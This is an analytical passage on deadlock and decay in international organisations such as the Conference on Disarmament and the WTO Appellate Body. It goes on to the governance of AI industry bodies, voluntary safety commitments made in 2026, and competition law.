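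CARICOM, the Caribbean Community, shows how a secretariat's location can make it hard to keep staff. Its founders put the secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana, to honour the country's prime minister. Guyana was then relatively prosperous, but it later became one of the poorest countries in the region, with a high murder rate. A 2012 review found that young professionals stayed only long enough to improve their CVs. At Georgetown's average hardship score, Gray's model predicts that an organisation is about as likely to be a zombie as to be alive.

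One objection to the hardship measure is that crime and instability in a host country could reduce trade directly, whoever works at the secretariat. Gray controlled for members' income and conflicts, and got similar results when she compared organisations within regions or used flight connections instead of hardship pay. These checks help, but none of them measures the staff. Her trade test also misses success at other work. The West African group ECOWAS, for example, did little for trade but became known for its peacekeeping.

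### A conference that can't agree on its programme

The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva has 65 member states and describes itself as the world's single multilateral forum for negotiating disarmament. With its predecessors, it produced the treaties on nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, chemical weapons and nuclear tests. It has not completed a treaty since 1996. The deadlock follows from how its rules combine:

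1. Members decide everything by consensus, including procedure.
2. They must adopt a programme of work each year, and negotiations can't begin without a mandate.
3. A government that opposes one treaty can therefore refuse the programme, which holds up every other subject as well.
4. The programme lapses when the year's session ends, so members have to agree all over again in January.

The test-ban treaty itself almost failed. India blocked it in the Conference in August 1996, so the treaty's supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September by 158 votes to 3.

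The main dispute since then has been over a treaty to ban the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons. Pakistan objects that a ban on new production would lock in India's larger stocks. In May 2009 the members adopted a programme that included negotiations on this treaty, but they failed to settle the practical arrangements before the session ended, and in 2010 Pakistan refused to renew the mandate.

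Members have since argued over whether a weaker programme is better than none. In 2013 Australia's ambassador said that a programme without a mandate to negotiate would "simply create the illusion of work", according to Reaching Critical Will's *A simplified programme of work*. Egypt's delegate replied that the way to move forward was to move forward. *Adoption of the 2013 annual report* (Irsten, 2013) reports that Myanmar's foreign minister called that year the seventeenth straight year of stalemate. By the same count, 2026 is the thirtieth.

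India proposed a programme in early 2024 that did not mention the fissile material treaty, and Pakistan blocked it anyway. Hindustan Times' *Pakistan scuttles arms control at Geneva citing FMCT signing pressure* (2024) gives the Indian view that Pakistan only wanted India's presidency to fail. Pakistan replied that other governments were holding the Conference hostage to a single treaty. Later that year members agreed to set up five discussion groups, and in August they adopted the groups' reports.

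The conference revived the groups in January 2025. The Conference on Disarmament (2025) reports 29 formal plenary meetings over 24 weeks that year. The groups discussed where members might agree, but their reports were also blocked. In TASS's *West sabotaging constructive talks at UN Conference on Disarmament*, Russia's envoy blames the United States and its allies. The 2026 agenda has the same eight items as the 2025 agenda.

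The consensus rule also keeps newcomers out. Twenty-eight countries have asked to join since 1982, and the Conference last admitted new members in 1999. In 2025 it accepted only 16 of 32 requests to attend as observers. That November, New Zealand's delegate complained that some states abused consensus to exclude observers (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 26th plenary meeting*, 2025).

### How one member disabled the WTO's appeal court

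The WTO's Appellate Body was the highest court for trade disputes. It had seven judges on four-year terms, and three of them heard each appeal. A ruling took effect unless every WTO member, including the winner, agreed to reject it, so rulings were almost impossible to block. But appointing a judge required consensus, so one government could stop the court by blocking appointments as the judges' terms ended.

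US governments of both parties thought the judges had exceeded their powers. They complained that the court missed its deadlines, treated its own past decisions as binding, and restricted US tariffs on unfairly cheap imports. In the staff account's terms, they were objecting to bureaucratic drift. The WTO's members can correct the judges by adopting a binding interpretation of the rules, but this takes a three-quarters majority and they have never done it, whereas the United States could block appointments alone.

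In May 2016 the Obama administration refused to reappoint a South Korean judge to the WTO's Appellate Body. WTO members filled that seat in November, but from 2017 the Trump administration blocked them from starting to choose replacements as other terms ended. By October 2018 only three judges remained, the minimum needed to hear an appeal. Two of their terms expired on 10 December 2019, and the last judge left on 30 November 2020. The Biden administration continued to block appointments.

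First-stage panels still hear disputes, but if the loser appeals, the panel's ruling can't take effect until the appeal is over, and there is nobody to hear it. Trade lawyers call this appealing into the void. By blocking appointments, the United States has in effect let any WTO member veto rulings against itself. Indonesia appealed this way in December 2022, after losing a European Union case against its ban on nickel ore exports.

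WTO members promised in 2022 to have a fully working dispute settlement system by 2024, but missed the deadline. By the end of 2025 the United States had turned down more than 90 requests to begin filling the seats on the Appellate Body, the WTO's appeals court, the later ones on behalf of 130 members. All seven seats are still empty in 2026. Other parts of the WTO still function, and its agreement on fishing subsidies came into force in September 2025. A study that counted whole organisations would record the WTO as surviving and miss the loss of its appeals court.

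### Ways round a veto

The willing members can go ahead without the one that objects. In April 2020 the European Union, China, Canada and others set up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, which uses an existing WTO rule that lets the parties to a dispute choose arbitration. Three arbitrators from a pool of ten hear each appeal. By mid-2025 the arrangement covered 57 of the WTO's 166 members, including every EU country, Japan and Britain.

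It binds only governments that join, and the United States, India and Indonesia have not, so it could not help the European Union with the nickel case. It may also reduce the pressure to restore the original court, because the governments that cared most about appeals now have a substitute. Still, a partial court that others can join later seems better than waiting for one government to change its mind.

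Supporters can also move the question to another forum. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons, works by consensus, and in 1996 its members could agree only to limit landmines. Canada then invited governments to negotiate a ban outside the convention. The final talks, in Oslo in 1997, allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, and the United States failed to get the exceptions it wanted. That December, 122 countries signed the ban. Norway began a similar process in 2007, after the convention's members failed to agree to negotiate a treaty on cluster munitions, and that process produced a ban in 2008.

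But the largest military powers, the United States, Russia and China, joined neither treaty. Similarly, no nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons. In the United Nations' *Secretary-General Urges Conference on Disarmament to Move Humanity Closer to Peace*, António Guterres attributes that treaty to most states' frustration with the slow pace of disarmament.

Governments now face this choice over autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026 members of the conventional weapons convention agreed to "elaborate" an instrument within two years, without committing to make it binding. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that most countries supported work towards a treaty, while activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. An agreement outside the convention could be stricter but would probably leave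 out some of the countries that are building the weapons.

A chair or a majority can instead reinterpret the rule. The UN Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the Security Council's permanent members, which could mean each must vote yes. Since 1946 the Council has let a resolution pass even when one of them abstains. This worked because all five could use the new reading and none lost its veto.

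Reinterpreting a rule is riskier when it overrides a member. At the 2010 climate talks in Cancún, the Mexican chair declared an agreement adopted over Bolivia's objection, saying that consensus did not give one country a veto. At Doha in 2012, another chair overrode Russia in much the same way. The following June, Russia, Belarus and Ukraine held up the agenda of one of the talks' main committees for its entire two-week session. In the Conference on Disarmament, China has rejected "consensus minus one". Some lawyers think WTO members could fill the court's seats by a vote, since the founding agreement allows voting when consensus fails. But the WTO's rules on disputes require consensus, and the United States would be unlikely to obey judges appointed by a vote.

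### The defence of consensus

Pakistan took over the presidency of the Conference on Disarmament in August 2026. Its representative, Tahir Hussain Andrabi, argued that the Conference had negotiated major treaties under essentially the same rules. He said the bus is not at fault if its passengers can't agree where to go. He added that governments would struggle to rebuild a forum that brings together all the militarily significant states, according to APP's *International security environment deteriorated markedly* (2026).

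Pakistan has an interest in defending the consensus rule because it has used it more than most, but Andrabi is right about the history. Members agreed on the Chemical Weapons Convention under a consensus rule in 1992, when relations between the major powers were unusually good. Switching to majority voting now might produce a fissile material treaty, but it could not make Pakistan sign.

A stronger reason for consensus is that some decisions could threaten a member's survival. United Nations minutes from 2018 record a speaker arguing that binding disarmament measures need consensus so that all states can protect their vital security interests. A government that could be outvoted on such a matter might not join. Powerful states would have the least reason to join, because they are best able to manage alone.

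Defenders also expect members to obey decisions they have accepted. This is plausible, and it matters in a body like ATLAS, where institutes that lose a vote might still have to build the component. But high compliance may only mean that members agreed to very little. Members can also withdraw their consent later. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states joined the landmine ban voluntarily, but all five left between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared Russia.

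None of this requires consensus on procedure. Emilio Izquierdo Miño, who presided over the Conference in 2022, told a UN committee that consensus had turned from an aim into an easy way to use a veto and avoid negotiating, according to a summary of his speech in the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2022). Members could keep consensus for adopting a treaty and let a majority admit observers, approve a timetable or appoint a chair. A government would then have to accept talks it disliked, but nobody could bind it to the result. Opponents fear that talks would gain momentum and eventually leave them isolated, which is presumably why they keep talks from starting.

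### When a dormant body is worth keeping

An inactive organisation can be useful later. Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, points out that it preserves legal authority, records and contacts at fairly low cost. Her example is the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation, which the United States and European governments set up in 1948 to run the Marshall Plan. By the late 1950s the aid had ended, and talks on a free trade area had failed. But members kept meeting and used the meetings to agree on a new purpose. In 1961 the organisation became the OECD, which compares and advises on economic policy.

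Suppose a dormant body costs its members $2 million a year. Each year there is a 5 percent chance that they will want to revive it, and starting a new one would cost $60 million. Keeping the dormant body saves them an average of $3 million a year in restart costs, so it is worth the $2 million.

That changes if the old body gets in the way of a new one. Suppose a working replacement would be worth $20 million a year, and keeping the old body lowers members' chance of having one by 10 percentage points. This adds an expected loss of $2 million a year, which brings the total cost to $4 million, and members would do better to close the old body.

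A dormant body is most likely to block a successor when it claims to be the only proper place for a subject. Governments that want no agreement can then insist that all talks stay there, and governments under pressure at home can point to its meetings as evidence that they are acting. Russia told the General Assembly's disarmament committee in 2025 that a shortage of forums was not the problem. The landmine ban suggests that a new forum can help with weapons that many countries can give up without waiting for the great powers. Russia has a better case on nuclear weapons, since a new forum without the nuclear states would not reduce their arsenals.

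A charter can lower this risk by stating that members may pursue the same aims elsewhere, and that a subgroup may use the body's staff and records if it pays for them. The second provision is easy to overlook, but other members may object to such use. In 2020 the United States objected to the use of WTO resources for the interim appeal arrangement.

### Signs of decay that a charter could make visible

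Gray recommends tracking an organisation's meetings and output against its own past record, because a body that makes three large decisions a year may be healthier than one that makes fifty small ones. Falling output with steady meetings usually suggests stagnation, but it can also mean members are in a long negotiation. Telling the two apart takes several years of figures.

Founders could require an annual report with a few figures that are hard to argue about:

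| Figure to report | Possible warning sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions on substance, listed apart from procedural ones | None for two years | Members split one decision into several |
| Proposals blocked or postponed, with the date of each | The same item returns every year | Sponsors withdraw items that would fail |
| Meetings held, and the rank of those attending | Members send junior staff who can't commit them | More meetings may produce nothing |
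| Posts unfilled, with the date each became vacant | A post stays empty for over six months | Temporary staff hide the gap |
| Dues unpaid, by member | Arrears grow, or a large member stops paying | Some members pay late every year |

Together, the figures help identify the cause. If members approve plans but posts stay empty and work runs late, the body probably needs money or better staff. If the posts are full and proposals keep failing, the members disagree, and extra staff won't help. CARICOM has had both problems. Its secretariat has struggled to recruit, and its members often send delegates who have no authority to commit their governments.

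When members must approve a report, their disputes can strip it of substance. In 2022 members of the Conference on Disarmament could not agree on their annual report to the General Assembly, so they cut it down to technical details such as the dates of the next session, leaving out the agenda, the discussion groups, the observers and the documents. In November 2026 procedural disputes also prevented members of the conventional weapons convention from reviewing how well governments were carrying it out, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). A charter should therefore let the secretariat publish the figures without the members' approval. An outside auditor should check the figures, because staff might be tempted to flatter their own performance.

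The Appellate Body needed a default that took effect without a new decision, such as letting judges stay until members chose their successors. Figures alone would not have saved it, since everyone could see its seats emptying for three years. The default would have removed the United States' easiest means of protest. A government that objected strongly enough might have ignored the rulings or left, but it would have had to do so openly, and other members could still have used the court.

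## What AI developers and governments have agreed so far

Existing AI bodies and pledges rarely deadlock as the Conference on Disarmament did, mainly because they seldom involve binding decisions. They are also young. The oldest, the Partnership on AI, turned ten in 2026, whereas the intergovernmental organisations that have ended lasted 23 years on average. The rules of these AI bodies and pledges are therefore better evidence of how much control the founders were willing to give up than of what will last.

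### Two industry forums

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI (PAI) in 2016. It is a non-profit whose members include universities, charities and media organisations as well as companies. The founders promised equal numbers of corporate and non-corporate directors and agreed to contribute money and research. Members can ignore PAI's recommendations without penalty. The digital rights group Access Now resigned in 2020, saying it had found no sign that PAI was changing its member companies' attitudes. Baidu, the only Chinese company in the group, left the same year.

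*Progress Through Partnership*, a timeline for the tenth anniversary of Partnership on AI (PAI), lists a database of AI failures that PAI launched in 2020 and a framework for labelling AI-generated media. Ten organisations backed the framework at its launch in 2023, and by the end of 2024 sixteen had reported on how they used it. Such self-reports are weak evidence that companies changed their conduct. PAI now plans an annual report on whether such actions have real effects, and a working group of members and outsiders will guide the method.

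PAI's emphasis has also moved. In 2018 safety-critical AI was one of its first four research topics, while its plan for 2027–2031 concentrates on trust, human connection, well-being and shared prosperity. Its founding purpose, to make AI benefit people and society, is broad enough to cover both, so PAI could change direction without rewriting it.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a narrower body, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023. Only companies that build the most advanced models can join, and Amazon and Meta did so in 2024. At the time of the announcement, the Forum had yet to write a charter, arrange funding or form an executive board to run it. It promised to set up an advisory board of people with varied backgrounds and to consult governments and civil society, but it did not promise outsiders seats on the executive board.

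One advantage of the Forum's small membership is that a company may be readier to admit a dangerous weakness to five rivals with similar problems than to a hundred organisations, some of which campaign against it. In 2025 the Forum's members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new capabilities. But outsiders can't check whether a member is withholding information, which is also the main objection to INPO's secrecy about nuclear plants.

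### A network of institutes that changed its name

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten governments and the European Union signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a report by the think tank CSIS, calls it the founding document of a network of national AI safety institutes, which are publicly funded bodies that test advanced models and do research. It is a very thin charter, with no specific goals, votes, dues or penalties. It says only that cooperation "may include" coordinating research, sharing information and developing tests together. Each government pays for its own institute.

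Signing the statement did not guarantee membership of the network. Germany and Italy signed but were not among the initial members, which were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The network had no admission rule, so the US government, which had launched it, announced the members. In September 2024 the US secretaries of commerce and state announced that Kenya would take the last place.

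In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, and the United States had been its first chair. Both countries had already renamed their own institutes that year. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February, and the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June.

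The work changed less than the name, because members had been running joint tests of models since 2024. But the new name lets a government measure what a model does without taking a position on whether it is safe. Britain and the United States had changed governments since the Seoul summit, so the renaming looks like a mild case of coalitional drift.

The American institute has since changed much more. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes how the institute lost one director within days of hiring him in April 2026 and the next after a few months. It has stopped publishing its research and changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.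 Critics fear political pressure on the institute's findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more money.

The network has no large secretariat of its own to make up for a weak member. If a member leaves a post empty or a report unpublished, the other members cannot call it a breach, because it breaks no promise in the Seoul statement.

A network that concentrates on measurement still has plenty of work to do. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a World Internet Conference report led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, assessed 24 countries. It found that most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker at technical testing and checking compliance. Fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

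### The Agentic AI Foundation's charter

The Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation, has much more detailed rules. In December 2025 Anthropic gave it the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI agents to outside tools. OpenAI and the payments company Block also contributed projects.

Bucknall and colleagues report that the charter allows at most eight platinum members, who pay the most. The same eight companies have held these places since the launch: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each appoints one member of the technical committee and one director to the governing board, which controls the budget and reviews new projects. The gold members share one director and have no seat on the technical committee. Silver and associate members have no seat on either body.

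The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) had 305 members in October. The platinum companies, which make up less than 3 percent of members, appoint eight of the nine directors. If each director has one vote and decisions need only a simple majority, any five platinum companies can pass a decision on their own.

During a three-year start-up period, any platinum member that has contributed a project can also veto charter amendments, new rules or policies, additional projects and any increase in the number of platinum members. Bucknall and colleagues list Anthropic, Block and OpenAI as the veto holders. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each have a board seat but no veto. A company such as Meta can't buy a ninth platinum place unless the limit rises, and any veto holder could block an increase until about December 2028.

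Two sister foundations, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) and the PyTorch Foundation, spread seats more widely. The PyTorch Foundation looks after software for building AI models.

| Rule | Agentic AI Foundation | CNCF | PyTorch Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on platinum members | Eight | None | None |
| Directors per platinum member | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Directors for gold members | 1 in total | 1 per 5 members, at most 3 | 1 per 3 members |
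| Directors for silver members | None | 1 per 10 members, at most 3 | 1 per 10 members, at most 3 |
| Other directors | None | 4, including 2 elected by developers | 2 |
| Start-up veto | Three years | None | None |

Suppose a foundation has 8 platinum, 21 gold and 30 silver members. Under the Agentic AI Foundation's rules, platinum members would appoint 8 of 9 directors. They would appoint 8 of 18 under CNCF's rules and 8 of 20 under PyTorch's, so they would need other votes for a majority. This comparison slightly understates the control platinum members could have at CNCF and PyTorch, because both can admit more of them, each with a seat. But this also means a newcomer with enough money can become a platinum member there, while the Agentic AI Foundation can't admit another when its eight places are full.

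There is a good case for founder control in the early years. Anthropic could have kept MCP, and a company has less reason to give away a valuable protocol if its rivals can join the next month and vote to redirect it. A temporary veto reassures the company. A small group can also keep a fast-growing project coherent and fix it quickly. MCP's developers added a method for controlling access in March 2025 and had moved to a better one by November, keeping the old one as a fallback for existing users. By comparison, much of the web took about two decades to adopt encryption. MCP is also open source, so anyone who dislikes its direction can copy the code and start a rival.

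Bucknall and colleagues doubt that a rival would get far, because the large companies that might back one already support MCP through the foundation. They also point out that some of the founders' control has no end date. Two lead maintainers hold final authority over MCP for life, and only they can propose changes to how the project is run. One of them chairs the foundation's technical committee. PyTorch also has a lead maintainer, but a large majority of its core maintainers can remove that person. Kubernetes, a CNCF project, has a steering committee that active contributors elect for two-year terms.

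In April 2026 the security firm OX Security reported that MCP's official software could run harmful commands if an attacker altered an application's settings. Anthropic replied that the settings were the application developer's responsibility. This was reasonable, because one proposed fix would have broken every existing server that started in the same way. But users who disagreed had no way to replace the people in charge of MCP.

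Bucknall and colleagues do not claim that anyone has abused this power. The start-up veto is easier to defend than the lifetime posts, since it gives founders time to settle the project and then ends. The lifetime posts will remain after the veto ends, and so will most of the founders' control over the foundation's best-known project.

### A White House commitment with dates but no penalties

In late September 2026, after a meeting with President Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (listed as SpaceX in later accounts) signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Amazon and Microsoft did not sign. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan in which the companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough authority, submit to outside audits,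 and have an independent board committee review progress.

The White House announced no way of enforcing the commitment. Trump called it "morally binding" and named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against companies for deceiving the public and so may be the agency best placed to pursue a broken public promise. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the administration's AI task force.

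The commitment originally had no dates. The companies agreed on some when they met the task force on 3 December, as Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, report:

| What each company promised | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
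| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt its own minimum standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to have independent directors meet and check whether it is complying | End of January 2027 |

These dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, but most are deadlines for setting things up. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company also sets its own standards, so six companies could adopt six different minimums and all comply. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a commercial reason to be lenient.

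In May 2024, sixteen AI companies, later joined by four more, promised to publish safety frameworks before a summit in Paris the following February. About a dozen of the twenty had done so by then or soon afterwards. The deadline was enough to make most of the leading developers write a framework, although the companies that missed it faced no formal consequence.

The commitment has no amendment clause, but the parties quickly added to it by meeting again, which worked because both sides wanted it. A later administration that lost interest could stop holding the meetings, and there is no permanent staff to keep asking for results. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued after the signing that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

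### The Paris Call and the Dumfries House principles

On 9 November 2026 governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists six signatory countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies signed, including Anthropic, Cohere, Mistral and OpenAI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not, though the declaration remains open to new signatories.

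The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, to give early warning of dangers and to shut systems down when things go wrong. All signatories also promised to disclose the capabilities and risks of advanced models and to develop common technical standards. The shutdown promise goes further than the White House commitment, whose published deadlines cover teams, audits and controls but not shutdowns.

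The Paris Call is looser in other respects. The Next Web reported in November that the call promises outside testing only "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. A company can therefore refuse a test by saying it is not appropriate. BetaKit adds that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments.

The Paris Call is unusual in having both governments and companies as signatories. Because companies have signed it, the International Law Commission's draft on non-binding agreements would not settle the Call's legal status. In practice, that status may matter less than the lack of a council or secretariat to decide whether a signatory has broken its commitments.

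An even less binding document followed on 4 December, when King Charles III presented the Dumfries House Principles for AI at Buckingham Palace. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attended. One principle is that developers and those who deploy AI should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". The principles are not meant to shape future regulation, so a company that endorses them accepts an aim but takes on hardly any obligation.

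### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed something more ambitious, an American organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before their release. He wanted it to resemble FINRA, the body through which US brokerages regulate themselves, and expected the industry to provide most of the money. OpenAI later confirmed that it was working on the idea with Google and Anthropic, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*.

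*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) recounts that the three companies first wanted federal oversight of the planned body, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. In September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027.

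The proposed body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. The plan does not yet settle who else could join, how they would vote, or what would happen to a member that broke the rules.

In early December 2026 the authority still appears to be a plan. At least one news aggregator has described it as already running, but the companies' confirmed statements and the original reporting support only an intention to launch. Signatories to the White House commitment are due to hire auditors by 31 December, perhaps before the authority that would certify them exists. If the authority later sets a high standard, some companies may have to replace an auditor they have just chosen, or may press for a standard that their auditor already meets.

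The companies that have made these agreements overlap, but few have joined all of them:

| Company | Frontier Model Forum | Platinum seat at the Agentic AI Foundation | White House commitment | Paris Call | Planning the Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
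| Meta | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

Anthropic and OpenAI could use the standards authority to turn the vaguer promises in the other texts into common tests. They would also have much influence over what those promises come to mean. In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. Cohere later signed the Paris Call, so it evidently does not object to joint commitments in general.

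A voluntary authority would lack FINRA's compulsory membership and government supervisor, so it would start out more like the chemical industry's early Responsible Care programme. It might do better than that programme if cloud providers, insurers or large customers refused to deal with developers that failed its tests, but so far that is only a possibility.

### What competition law allows

Competitors that cooperate on safety may break competition law. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements almost automatically, such as those to fix prices or limit output. They judge most others, including most technical standards, by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition.

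The antitrust risk depends on what AI developers agree to do. The White House commitment creates little risk, because each company can hire an auditor and form a committee on its own. A shared test for whether models help people make biological weapons would probably be lawful too, if the companies didn't discuss prices or product plans. An agreement by three companies to delay their next models would be much riskier, because it could look like a limit on output.

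A real safety purpose does not fully protect companies from antitrust liability, because they can use safety rules against rivals. In the early 1980s, makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wires, feared competition from plastic. They recruited 230 people to join a fire safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit at its annual meeting. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. In 1988 the US Supreme Court ruled that the main organiser could not escape antitrust liability by claiming it had been trying to influence government, even though many states and cities routinely adopted the association's code as law.

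Officials and companies disagree about whether AI developers need an antitrust exemption to coordinate on safety. The issue became urgent in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of the most advanced systems. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, saw no need for an exemption and cited the airline industry as a precedent. Ferguson, the FTC chairman, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for one. He thought the companies were asking for barriers to protect them from challengers.

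A narrow version of Lehane's claim has some official support. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC stated that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. That reasoning applies much better to warnings about a dangerous flaw in a model than to a joint slowdown. Ferguson's worry applies to rules that only the largest companies could afford to follow, so both men could be right about different things a consortium might do.

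Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a bill that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. By mid-September it had become part of the annual defence bill, according to a person cited by NDTV Profit, but Congress looked unlikely to pass any AI proposal before the end of the year. The bill's legal protection covers only information sharing, so companies that wanted to agree on a pause would still need protection from another source.

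Opponents of a broader exemption suspect the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for one "a ruse" and argue that safety talks can take place under a suitable structure until Washington provides leadership. Their suspicion is reasonable when developers ask for a general freedom to coordinate, but harder to justify when a bill lists the subjects developers may discuss.

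The loss of federal oversight also leaves the planned standards authority in a weaker legal position than FINRA. US courts have held that antitrust law does not apply in parts of the securities industry where Congress has given a government regulator authority over the conduct and the regulator actively supervises it. A private AI authority could not rely on these rulings. Even if Congress passed an antitrust exemption, it would not protect the companies from European competition law.

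An American law of 2004 could give the authority limited protection from antitrust damages. A standards body that notifies the Justice Department and the FTC of its work normally has to pay only actual damages, rather than triple damages, if it loses a private antitrust case. The law does not protect the companies that take part, and it covers only bodies with open participation, a balance of interests, fair procedures, a right of appeal and decisions by consensus. A body that three large developers controlled would struggle to qualify, so its founders have a legal as well as a political reason to share power.

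## Rival designs for a safety consortium of AI developers

Under the agreements of 2026, each developer still sets most of its own safety standards. Researchers and think tanks have proposed stronger bodies, and the industry is planning one. Developers could have votes in a proposed federation of research groups, and probably would in the regulator the industry is planning. The other four designs are organisations of governments that would hire, consult or restrict developers but not give them votes.

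### Research networks and laboratories

The loosest design starts with small collaborations. A mathematician, an engineer who trains models and a policy specialist might work together on one part of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Successful groups would link up, share computers and eventually apply together for government money, as the physicists behind ATLAS did over many years.

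The best argument for a federation of institutes is that researchers don't yet agree on what the safety problem is. A government that set one grand goal now might commit thousands of people to the wrong one, while a federation could pursue several at once. Nobody has written a charter for such a federation. If the founders copied ATLAS, each institute would get a vote, and a developer's research team could join as one institute among many. But the federation would need access to developers' most advanced models and couldn't force developers to grant it.

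A "CERN for AI" would be a single public institution with far more money. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, an early 2025 blueprint, puts the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. Supporters argue that European research is scattered and short of computing power, and that a public laboratory could build trustworthy AI in a way that outsiders can check.

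Representatives of the member countries would decide strategy, and a director and programme leaders would run the daily work. Companies could advise and pay for programmes, but not vote. Strategic decisions could require both a supermajority of all full members and a separate supermajority of the founders, who would negotiate the exact thresholds. Members could suspend or expel a country that leaked technology or deliberately obstructed the work.

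The original CERN has its own treaty, but the Centre for Future Generations considers that route too slow. It prefers a Joint Undertaking, a type of public-private research body that the EU can create under its existing treaties. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, is a Joint Undertaking that started work ten months after it was proposed. It then struggled to hire and had only 36 staff by the end of 2023, so a quick legal start doesn't guarantee a working organisation. A separate treaty might also commit governments more firmly, and Wells considered such commitment one reason for CERN's long life.

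### Joint projects to build advanced AI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) goes further, proposing that the United States and eight allies found a project modelled on Intelsat, the satellite consortium in which members' voting power depended on their investment. The countries would hire one or more companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning here AI that can do nearly all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The countries would allow very large training runs outside the project only with its approval.

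The case for a consortium modelled on Intelsat is mainly political. Forethought argues that the United States is more likely to join if it decides most matters, and that its allies need a say in only a few, such as when to release a model. A monopoly would also let the project pause at a dangerous moment without losing to a rival. However, Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* does not claim that this design is clearly better than one based on CERN or the Manhattan Project.

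Most decisions would need a simple majority of votes, and major ones two thirds. The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares and the other founders 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to countries that follow the project's rules, and the remaining 23 percent would go on sale in stages. Companies could buy shares but not vote. The American share of the votes therefore depends on who else can vote:

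| Shares that carry votes | American share of the votes |
|---|---|
| Founders' shares only, before any sales | 52 ÷ 67, or 78% |
| Founders' shares and those of rule-following countries | 52 ÷ 77, or 68% |
| All shares, with governments buying the last 23% | 52% |

In the first two cases the United States could reach two thirds alone. As a second safeguard, the proposal also requires two thirds of the founding members (six of the nine) to agree to major decisions. But Forethought left this rule out of the draft treaty in the appendix. If governments adopted that text and counted votes in either of the first two ways, the United States could amend the treaty without anyone else's consent.

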